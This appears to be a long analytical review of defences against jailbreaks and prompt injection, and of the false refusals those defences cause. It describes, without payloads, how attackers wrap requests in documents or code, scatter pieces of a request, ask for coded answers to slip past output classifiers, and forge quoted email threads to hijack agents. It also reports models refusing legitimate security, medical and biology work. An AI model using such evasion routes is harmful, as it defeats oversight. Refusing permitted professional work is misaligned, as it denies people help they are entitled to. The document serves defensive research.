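Hu and colleagues tested CCFC on two small open models. Among the attacks in the table, GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a request, AutoDAN and PAIR search automatically for wording that gets the model to comply, and DeepInception places the request in a nested fictional story. The table also includes DATDP, an earlier defence that has a model assess the prompt for harm several times and takes a weighted vote.

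| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, DATDP | Vicuna, CCFC | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, CCFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 12% | 6% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 2% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

CCFC clearly works better than no defence on these attacks. Its advantage over DATDP, which recovers no request, is much less certain. The abstract reports that CCFC cuts success rates by 50% to 75% compared with the best earlier defences. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per attack. If so, the 50% reduction is from six successes to three, and the 75% reduction from four to one. For Vicuna, the paper's text gives rates of 2% for GCG and 4% for AutoDAN and PAIR, which differ from those in its table.

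Scoring answers with a list of refusal phrases may also favour CCFC over some other defences, because CCFC returns a stock refusal whenever it detects a problem. A defence that paraphrases the prompt could produce a harmless answer that contains none of those phrases, and that answer would count as a successful attack.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from extracting the request. In one printed example, a role-play prompt asks for help breaking into government databases. The extracted request still contains the fictional setting, and the target model answers it. The system refuses only because the safety check flags the model's answer to the full prompt.

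The closest comparison to CCFC is Self-Examination, in which the model checks its own answer without recovering the underlying request. On Vicuna, DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fiction, succeeded 88% of the time against Self-Examination and 2% against CCFC. Recovering the request therefore probably helped against nested fiction, unless CCFC had a better safety check.

CCFC had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. On 500 varied instructions, the average score went from 4.34 to 4.35 for Vicuna and from 4.43 to 4.40 for Llama 2. This is a mild test, because the extractor is told to look for "core harmful intent" and seems more likely to overstate the danger of a chemist's genuine form than of a typical chat message. Hu and colleagues report no test on such documents.

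Hu and colleagues also did not test any attack written to defeat CCFC. An attacker who knew about it could target the extractor, a language model that reads the attacker's text. The researchers acknowledge that extraction may be difficult when a prompt embeds harmful intent in a coherent context, as a good document wrapper does.

### A safety report in front of the prompt

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a report on the prompt's risks in place of the one-line request. A separate model writes the report, and the system either blocks the prompt or passes it to the protected model with the report in front. Passing on the full prompt keeps the document available, which should help when the meaning of a request depends on it.

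The light version uses a small guard model to label the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe in one pass. It blocks unsafe prompts and adds a report of about 28 tokens to the rest. The heavier version is an agent that can list the people and things a prompt mentions, search for known jailbreak patterns and run other classifiers before it decides. Its reports averaged about 303 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model and 186 with GPT-OSS-20B. These averages exclude the tokens the agent uses while investigating.

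The table shows success rates for AdvBench requests sent to the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking. The last column gives the average harm of answers given without a defence, which a judge model scored from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance).

| Attack | No defence | Light version | Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent, GPT-OSS-20B | Harm without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCite (invented citations) | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% | 1.00 |
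| DRA (disguised request to reconstruct) | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% | 3.18 |
| Story lure, one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% | 2.04 |
| Story lure, several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% | 2.26 |
| AutoRAN (targets the reasoning) | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% | 2.77 |

DarkCite is the closest of these to a professional document. The defence cut its success rate on this model from 82% to 7%, but mostly by turning harmless answers into refusals. The success rate counts every answer that contains no refusal or safety phrase, and the undefended answers had an average harm score of 1.00, which means the judge found almost nothing harmful in them.

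The DRA results are more informative because the undefended answers were harmful. The light version lowered their average score from 3.18 to 2.33, and the agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered it to 1.00.

The light version can fail when a prompt claims a respectable purpose. In one example, a prompt asked about methods of identity theft as part of an educational framework for students. The guard labelled it safe, and the protected model praised the work and offered suggestions. The "safe" report may even have been worse than no report, since it lent credibility to the disguise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent flagged the same prompt as suspicious and the model became cautious. With GPT-OSS-20B, the agent blocked it.

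Xu and colleagues don't separate the prompts that the defender blocked from those that the model refused after reading a report. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the reports, which are the new idea, did more than an ordinary filter would have. They also don't test the defence on harmless requests or against attacks adapted to it, such as a document that includes an imitation safety report.

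### Classifiers that read the answer

A system can avoid having to recover the request from its document by judging the output instead. If the model writes crane folds in box 12 of a form, an *output classifier* needs to recognise only the folds, whether or not a ministry issued the form.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They also disguised the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to ignore the presentation. One classifier screens the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

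Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a subject. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This was a much harder test than the one used for CCFC, because the attackers could change their approach after every failure.

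The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Later classifiers raised the share of new jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%, while refusing 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic and using 23.7% more compute. The 95% figure comes from automated tests, and the long human test was run on the prototype rather than on these later classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak of the first generation.

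Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways past these classifiers. In one, attackers defeated the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a body of code and having the model reassemble them. The crane form spreads out its request in the same way. In the other, attackers had the model write its answer in coded language, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings. An output classifier that never sees the prompt can't decode such an answer, just as back-translation would fail on "the parcel".

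Disguises of this kind make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks combined a scattered request with a disguised answer. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The new version replaces the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. So Anthropic's best defence needs the document to work out what the answer means, and does not judge the content entirely apart from it.

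To reduce computation, a probe on the guarded model's own activations checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Training such a probe on documents can lead it to treat a document's format as a sign of harmful content. Suppose all the training forms begin with the same twelve boxes, but half end with a request the model should refuse and half with a harmless one. If the probe learns to predict the final label at every token, it will give the shared opening a 50% chance of leading to a harmful request, and every genuine form will look suspicious from the start.

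Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position t in proportion to

exp(z_t / τ)

where z_t is the probe's harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant, here 1. If the opening scores −4 and the crane folds score +4, the folds count e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. If it gives a high score to part of a harmless form, that part dominates the calculation and the training corrects it. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single alarming word from triggering the probe.

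The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
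| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and well supported, but the evidence that the final version is the most robust is weaker. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The two-stage version's rate would give 1.7 on average over the same number, so the difference is little evidence of improvement. The bounties, test questions and guarded models also changed between some of the tests. Together, the three exchange systems had eight vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, which suggests that reading the prompt and answer together helps.

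No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the table gives 0.073% for the paper's own version of the older design, so something other than the new design probably caused much of that drop. Most traffic is also unrelated to weapons or chemistry, so a low average can hide a high rate among chemists.

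### Classifiers in use

Anthropic also uses classifiers to limit help with cyberattacks. SC Media reported the company's results from an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and retry whenever the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 with its safeguards and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The underlying models also differ, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap.

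Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and considered the bypass minor. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The account doesn't mention whether the prompts imitated any kind of document.

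Cybersecurity is also where judging the output alone works least well. Code that breaks into a server is the same whether a criminal or a hired tester asked for it. In a separate post on these safeguards, Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can claim authorisation in a document but can't prove it that way, so Anthropic chose to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to verify users. The museum with the crane form would be blocked too.

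### Six filters against a code wrapper

Most companies don't have Anthropic's classifiers, but they can add an existing filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran ten jailbreaks through six filters, checking both the prompts and the answers. It used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

CodeChameleon, which encodes a request inside a code-completion task, is one of the attacks closest to a document wrapper. Without a filter, it succeeded on GPT-4o 71% of the time. The table shows how well the filters stopped it and how often they wrongly flagged the plainly worded harmless requests.

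| Filter | Flagged the prompt | Flagged the answer | Missed both | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 0% | not applicable | 100% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard could judge the answer much more easily than the prompt, as one would expect if the wrapper hides the request but not the result. The moderation service caught 77% of harmful requests in plain wording but only 10% of the same requests in code.

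InjecGuard did the reverse, flagging every coded prompt but only 47% of the plain harmful requests, so it must have been reacting to the wrapper. Llama Guard had seemed to do something similar with papers about attacks. InjecGuard might therefore flag a programmer's unusual but harmless code-completion task. Its 6% false-alarm rate doesn't reflect this risk because the harmless requests had no wrappers.

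Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. PromptGuard's results don't support that conclusion, because it also flagged every harmless request. The results for the reasoning model o3 support it much better, though o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample.

The "missed both" column overstates the remaining danger because it includes prompts that GPT-4o refused on its own. With the moderation service, at most 41% of the attacks could have produced a harmful answer that reached the user, and the true figure could be as low as 12%. Other parts of the results contain errors. For example, Llama Guard reportedly flagged 92% of the prompts to GPT-4 Turbo for ReNeLLM, the attack that uses unfinished code, tables and stories, but missed 21% of the attacks.

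The researchers did not adapt the attacks to the filters. An attacker who gets blocked can ask for a coded answer, as Anthropic's testers did. A coded answer might well have passed the filters in this study, because the researchers ran each filter on the prompt and the answer separately.

### Marking a document as data

When an office assistant reads an invoice from a stranger, the danger is usually a prompt injection, and the defence can use information that a jailbreak filter lacks, namely which text came from the user and which came from outside. The application can put the invoice between markers or in a separate field, and instruct the model to treat everything there as information, not instructions. Some developers also train the model to respect this boundary. StruQ, which Xu and colleagues discuss as earlier work, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data in this way.

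The marking helps only if the model acts on it. Rahman and Kim found that labelling a web page as untrusted did not stop all leaks of a secret token, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label inside a model. A model may therefore still follow a planted sentence that reads like part of the user's task.

The marking also does not stop false information. If someone changes a figure in a datasheet, an assistant that treats the datasheet purely as data will copy the wrong figure.

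Marking also does little against a document wrapper. The user who sends the crane form asks the model to fill it in, and marking treats the user's instructions as trusted. The blank box itself contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

Limits on what an assistant can do or send are a useful addition because they don't depend on how the model interprets the document. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of nine defences against prompt injection in which an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but did not break output filtering with fixed rules.

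### Tests that give the defence the plain request

Zhang and colleagues mainly examine a testing error that can make a defence look far better than it is. In a jailbreak test, a researcher disguises a plain request as an attack, and the test software often stores both versions. If the software passes the plain request to the defence and the disguised version to the target model, the defence is given the request it was supposed to uncover. In real use, it would receive only the disguised version.

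The researchers measured the effect with WildGuard, a text-only guard model. The attacks disguised each request as a code-completion task or as formal logic. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised prompts, and the target models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard blocked 98 when given the plain requests instead.

The paper's title refers to the guard's share of all refusals:

share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

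The guard accounts for 45% of the combined blocks and refusals (28/62) when it blocks 28 requests and the model refuses 34, and for 99% when it blocks 98 and the model refuses about one. In a table with only the total, the guard would also appear to have stopped the requests that the model refused.

The share doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. The change in attack success does. These are the rates for code-completion attacks on InternVL3 8B, an open model that reads text and images:

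| Defence | No defence | Defence reads the attack as sent | Defence reads the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| ECSO | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| SemanticSmooth | 57% | 2% | 3% |

WildGuard's real benefit was nine points, though the faulty test measured 56. ECSO checks the model's first answer and can write a new one. It acts only on prompts with an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated picture. ECSO's benefit almost disappeared when it read the attack as sent.

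Giving the plain request to the step of ECSO that writes the new answer produced much of the effect, because the model was then no longer answering the attack. Giving it to the detection step made no significant difference, though Zhang and colleagues had expected the plain request to help mainly by making harm easier to detect.

SemanticSmooth answers several paraphrases of the prompt and takes a majority vote, so it gained nothing from the plain request. Its success against code completion suggests that defences may work by breaking up a wrapper, even if they don't find the request inside. It did much worse against formal logic, lowering the attack's success rate only from 39% to 30%.

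WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text but none when the same words were sent as images, because it can't read images. A guard that can read images blocked 99 in both formats. Scanned forms and letters are also images, so a text-only guard would miss a request in one unless the system extracted the text first.

An audit of the benchmark and four other sets of test software found that the error would be easy to make, but identified no published result inflated by the error. The only confirmed case was in the researchers' own tests of ECSO.

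Of the defences here, CCFC and Safety Context Injection are the most exposed to the error of testing with the benchmark's plain request instead of the wrapped prompt, because each has a separate component that reads the prompt before the target model answers. If a test of CCFC used the plain request as the "core", the defence would appear to recover the request perfectly. The printed examples suggest that this didn't happen. CCFC's extracted request still had its fictional setting, and the educational framing misled the light guard in Safety Context Injection, which it probably couldn't have done if the guard had read only the plain request. One example from each paper can't rule out the error in the other tests.

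Xin and colleagues' results look safe for a similar reason. OpenAI's moderation service could not have dropped from 77% to 10% on coded prompts if it had received the plain versions. Back-translation and output classifiers work from the answer, so a plain request in the test data does not help them. Anthropic's human testers attacked a running system, where the classifiers received only what the testers typed and what the model wrote back.

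## What strict screening costs real professionals

A defence that removes the document can also remove a good reason to answer, such as a client's permission for a penetration test. In Farzam and colleagues' notation, a genuine permission letter from the client changes r − b, so a model that ignores the letter bases its decision on the wrong value.

But a letter claiming permission can't prove it when it's only text in a prompt. Anyone can type one, and a criminal has more reason than most to do so.

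### Permission that a model can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this reply into a short proof. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An AI assistant should act on the email if the approval is real and ignore it if the approval is made up. If nothing the assistant can check distinguishes the two cases, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of paying a fraudster is then p, and its chance of turning away an honest employee is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

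The proof is sound, but it assumes that the two cases look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such pairs do not necessarily exist everywhere, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They predict, but do not prove, that the problem will become more common as AI agents work with less supervision.

The same reasoning applies to document wrappers, because a real tester and an impostor can send the same letter. But the proof doesn't compare the harm of answering an impostor with the harm of refusing a real tester. Suppose 1 in 100 senders is lying, answering a liar does harm H, and refusing an honest tester does harm L. Answering everyone is better than refusing everyone if 99 × L is greater than H. Help with testing a web server might well meet that condition, but instructions for a nerve agent wouldn't, even if liars were much rarer. A letter that can't be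 verified can therefore be a good enough reason to answer in one field and not in another.

The paper's experiments test a different kind of failure. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or made a neutral request or invitation. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. The claim made little difference, and the main problem was that the model ignored the limits of the user's request.

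A stronger attack used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite emails repeatedly until another copy of the same model sent a reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The successful rewrites most often forged an earlier message from the user in a quoted thread. A rule that only the user's own messages can grant permission should have stopped those forgeries, but it would also make the model ignore genuine approvals that arrive in forwarded threads.

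### Refusing more and telling cases apart

A developer can lower an attack's success rate by making a model better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, or by making it refuse more of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements, separates the two. If refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a legitimate one is a false alarm, then

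d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A model that refuses at random has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means that it separates the two kinds of request better.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. After some change it refuses 97% and 25%, so its d′ is 1.88 + 0.67, or 2.55. The model is no better at telling the cases apart, and it now refuses two and a half times as many legitimate requests. A report that covered only attacks would make the change look like a large improvement, because failures fell from 10% to 3%.

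A second quantity, the *criterion*, measures how ready the model is to refuse:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The criterion is 0 before the change and −0.60 after it. A lower value means a greater readiness to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to find out what system prompts do. They wrote 72 prompts, which gave a model one of eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. Some prompts were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some also told the model what to do in doubtful cases. They tested 13 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming. The table shows the effect of clearer prompts, with the averages converted back into approximate refusal rates:

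| System prompt | d′ | Criterion | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer prompts made the models refuse more requests of every kind, while the small changes in d′ could easily be due to chance. The choice of priority also affected the criterion more than d′. It explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in d′. d′ varied far more with the choice of model, from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open-weight models.

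The evidence on leading commercial models is thin, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The scoring also counts a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. The system prompts set priorities for the models but included no information about the user, so the study doesn't rule out that reliable information that a user is a tester would raise d′.

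### Why most flags can be false

Even a detector with a respectable d′ can be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other prompts:

- Attacks flagged: 80% of 100 = 80
- Legitimate prompts flagged: 5% of 99,900 = 4,995
- Total flags: 5,075

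Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged prompts, or 1.6%, are attacks. If the company blocks every flagged prompt, it turns away about 62 legitimate users for each attack it stops.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more attacks through. To get the false alarms down to 80, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. At that rate this detector, which has a d′ of 2.49, would catch only about 25 of the 100 attacks. Catching 80 with so few false alarms would take a d′ of about 4.0. A company can also avoid the worst of this tradeoff by using a low-compute detector only to choose which prompts get a closer look, as Anthropic does with its probe.

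### False refusals in security

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served legitimate defensive work, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

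Claiming permission seems to have made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised exercise, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claims but kept the tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably had some effect, even if students made them mainly when their requests were riskier. The overall rates imply that only about 140 prompts contained such a claim, so this drop amounts to roughly 11 refusals.

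The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, and the refusals include answers that were given but were too general to be useful. Among newer models tested in CyberDualEval, professional introductions made Claude Opus 5.5 help with fewer safe tasks and made GPT-5.6 Terra attempt more risky ones. An honest tester therefore can't know whether mentioning a client's permission will help.

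### False refusals in medicine, research and law

The highest recent refusal rates come from medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 20.0% of questions about published abstracts, and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of these questions and none of the rare-disease cases. Most of the refused exam questions were about basic science rather than patients.

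The rare-disease prompt described the model as assisting a specialist physician. To test whether this framing caused the refusals, Okonkwo and colleagues reran the refused cases with a neutral prompt, and Fable 5 still refused 90.7%. They did not rerun the original prompt, so chance could explain some of the 104 cases that Fable 5 answered the second time.

The paper also breaks down refusal rates by the collection each case came from. It attributes these rates to the original prompt, which must be a mistake, because one collection's rate of 48.8% would mean 42 cases without a refusal, and the original prompt produced only seven in total. The figures add up exactly to the 1,011 refusals under the neutral prompt. If they belong to that prompt, the subject of the case mattered much more than the framing, since neutral wording stopped the refusal in about half of the 82 refused cases in one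 collection, mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, but in only 2 of 624 in a collection of inherited metabolic disorders.

The rare-disease refusals were blank replies that the API marked as refusals, which suggests that a separate filter produced them. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are a likely cause, since both subjects involve genes and disease mechanisms.

Other medical tests show much lower refusal rates. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 conversations related to mental health and Claude Opus 5 refused 10, while the other 18 models refused none. All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned neurodegenerative disease, including its mechanisms, which fits the pattern in the exam questions. Some of the requests Opus 5 refused were about patient care and written in a clinician's voice. *HealMed* (2026), which tested open-ended medical questions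 in nine languages, found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. How often a doctor is refused will depend heavily on the model and on how close the question comes to a restricted subject.

Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse requests from biology research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same task, but one names a harmless human protein, one names a protein from a serious pathogen, and one names a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models given identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%.

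The researchers scored each model by taking its refusal rate on the controlled proteins and subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the controlled proteins, so its extra refusals were of safer work.

However, a high score isn't clearly good, because models may earn part of it by refusing to help with countermeasures. One of the prompts about controlled proteins asked for a molecule that binds to a bacterial toxin, which an antidote may need to do. The researchers describe the controlled-protein prompts as having a legitimate research context, and they wrote 15 separate prompts that any safe model should refuse.

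No comparable measurement of refusals seems to exist for law. The closest evidence is Heimann and colleagues' test of guard models on contracts, in which two guards flagged every clean contract. A law firm that blocked flagged documents could not have used either guard.

### Training without stock refusals

Some false refusals may come from the wording of the training examples. A typical example opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on 256 safety examples in different versions, along with ordinary instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

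| Training examples | Answered safe but alarming requests | Answered AdvBench requests | Answered other malicious requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |

With the refusal phrase removed and the reason kept, the model answered far more of the safe requests. It also became better at distinguishing safe requests from harmful ones. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.6 if AdvBench supplies the harmful requests, or to 2.1 with the other malicious requests. Average success rates on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts were about the same, at 20% with reasons only and 21% with both parts.

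Kim and Kim suggest that a repeated opening teaches the model to associate refusal with particular words. In one test, they replaced the refusal phrase with "Thank you for asking!", and the model still answered only 44% of the safe requests. A fixed opening therefore caused most of the drop in safe requests answered, even when it expressed no refusal. In another test, they attached the refusal phrase only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When that word was "money", the share of harmless questions answered fell from 60% to 36%.

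The method works on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a person could easily recognise most of the safe requests, such as how to "shoot" a good photo. A malware analyst's requests are harder to judge because the work involves real exploits and the alarming words have their usual meaning, so better training on harmless uses of "shoot" may do little to help.

### Answering the safe part

A model can also withhold only the dangerous part of an answer. OpenAI introduced this approach, called *safe completions*, with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training reward

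r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Take the workshop form with an empty box for the prohibited crane folds, and some made-up scores. Completing the whole form might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Filling in everything except the folds and suggesting a folding class might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so training would favour it.

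Because the reward depends on the model's output, a respectable framing should be less effective. In the paper's example, o3, an earlier model trained with refusals, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the question was framed as engineering, but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

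Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the others. Human reviewers judged a sample of answers about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

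These gains overstate the benefit to professionals. The helpfulness score, which was automated, rose most on malicious prompts, where a flat refusal gets 1 point out of 4 and a concrete safe alternative gets 3. The gain was small on legitimate and ambiguous prompts. It was larger on 620 prompts related to biological risks, at about half a point with no loss of safety. But a professional who needs the withheld part still doesn't get it, so the museum that wants to unfold its paper cranes would receive a completed form without the folds.

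### Checking the user outside the conversation

A developer can give professionals the withheld part if it checks who they are without relying on the prompt. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes such a programme for security work. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers and still bans uses such as creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red adds models specialised in security.

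OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often models completed advanced security requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Blue removes the separate filters that screen security requests, but the model itself still refuses some of them. The half-point rise suggests that nearly all the refusals on these requests came from the model. Blue is meant for less aggressive work, so the test may understate its value to defenders. For advanced testing, though, approving the user made almost no difference until OpenAI also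 supplied a different model.

The 95% completion rate measures how readily GPT-5.6-Cyber helps, but not how well it distinguishes legitimate requests from harmful ones. It might be just as helpful to a criminal who gained access, so the programme's safety depends heavily on who is admitted and on the remaining checks.

Those checks exclude some legitimate users. For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. After finding an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Models can still refuse an approved user's request if it looks offensive or too ambiguous.

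Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is similar. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit checking, and says that verified professionals can get less restrictive ones. It describes three tiers of access and notes that everyday secure programming requires none of them.

Verifying a tester's identity doesn't prove that the client has given permission, so a verified tester could still attack a company that never agreed to it. OpenAI tells users to check that they own the systems involved or have explicit authorisation to test them, but here again it has only the user's word. Verification does make lying riskier, because the AI developer knows who lied and can withdraw their access. To meet the condition in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, a trusted source would have to confirm that the particular action is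 appropriate. For a penetration test, the client could do this by telling the developer directly which systems the tester may attack, and until when.
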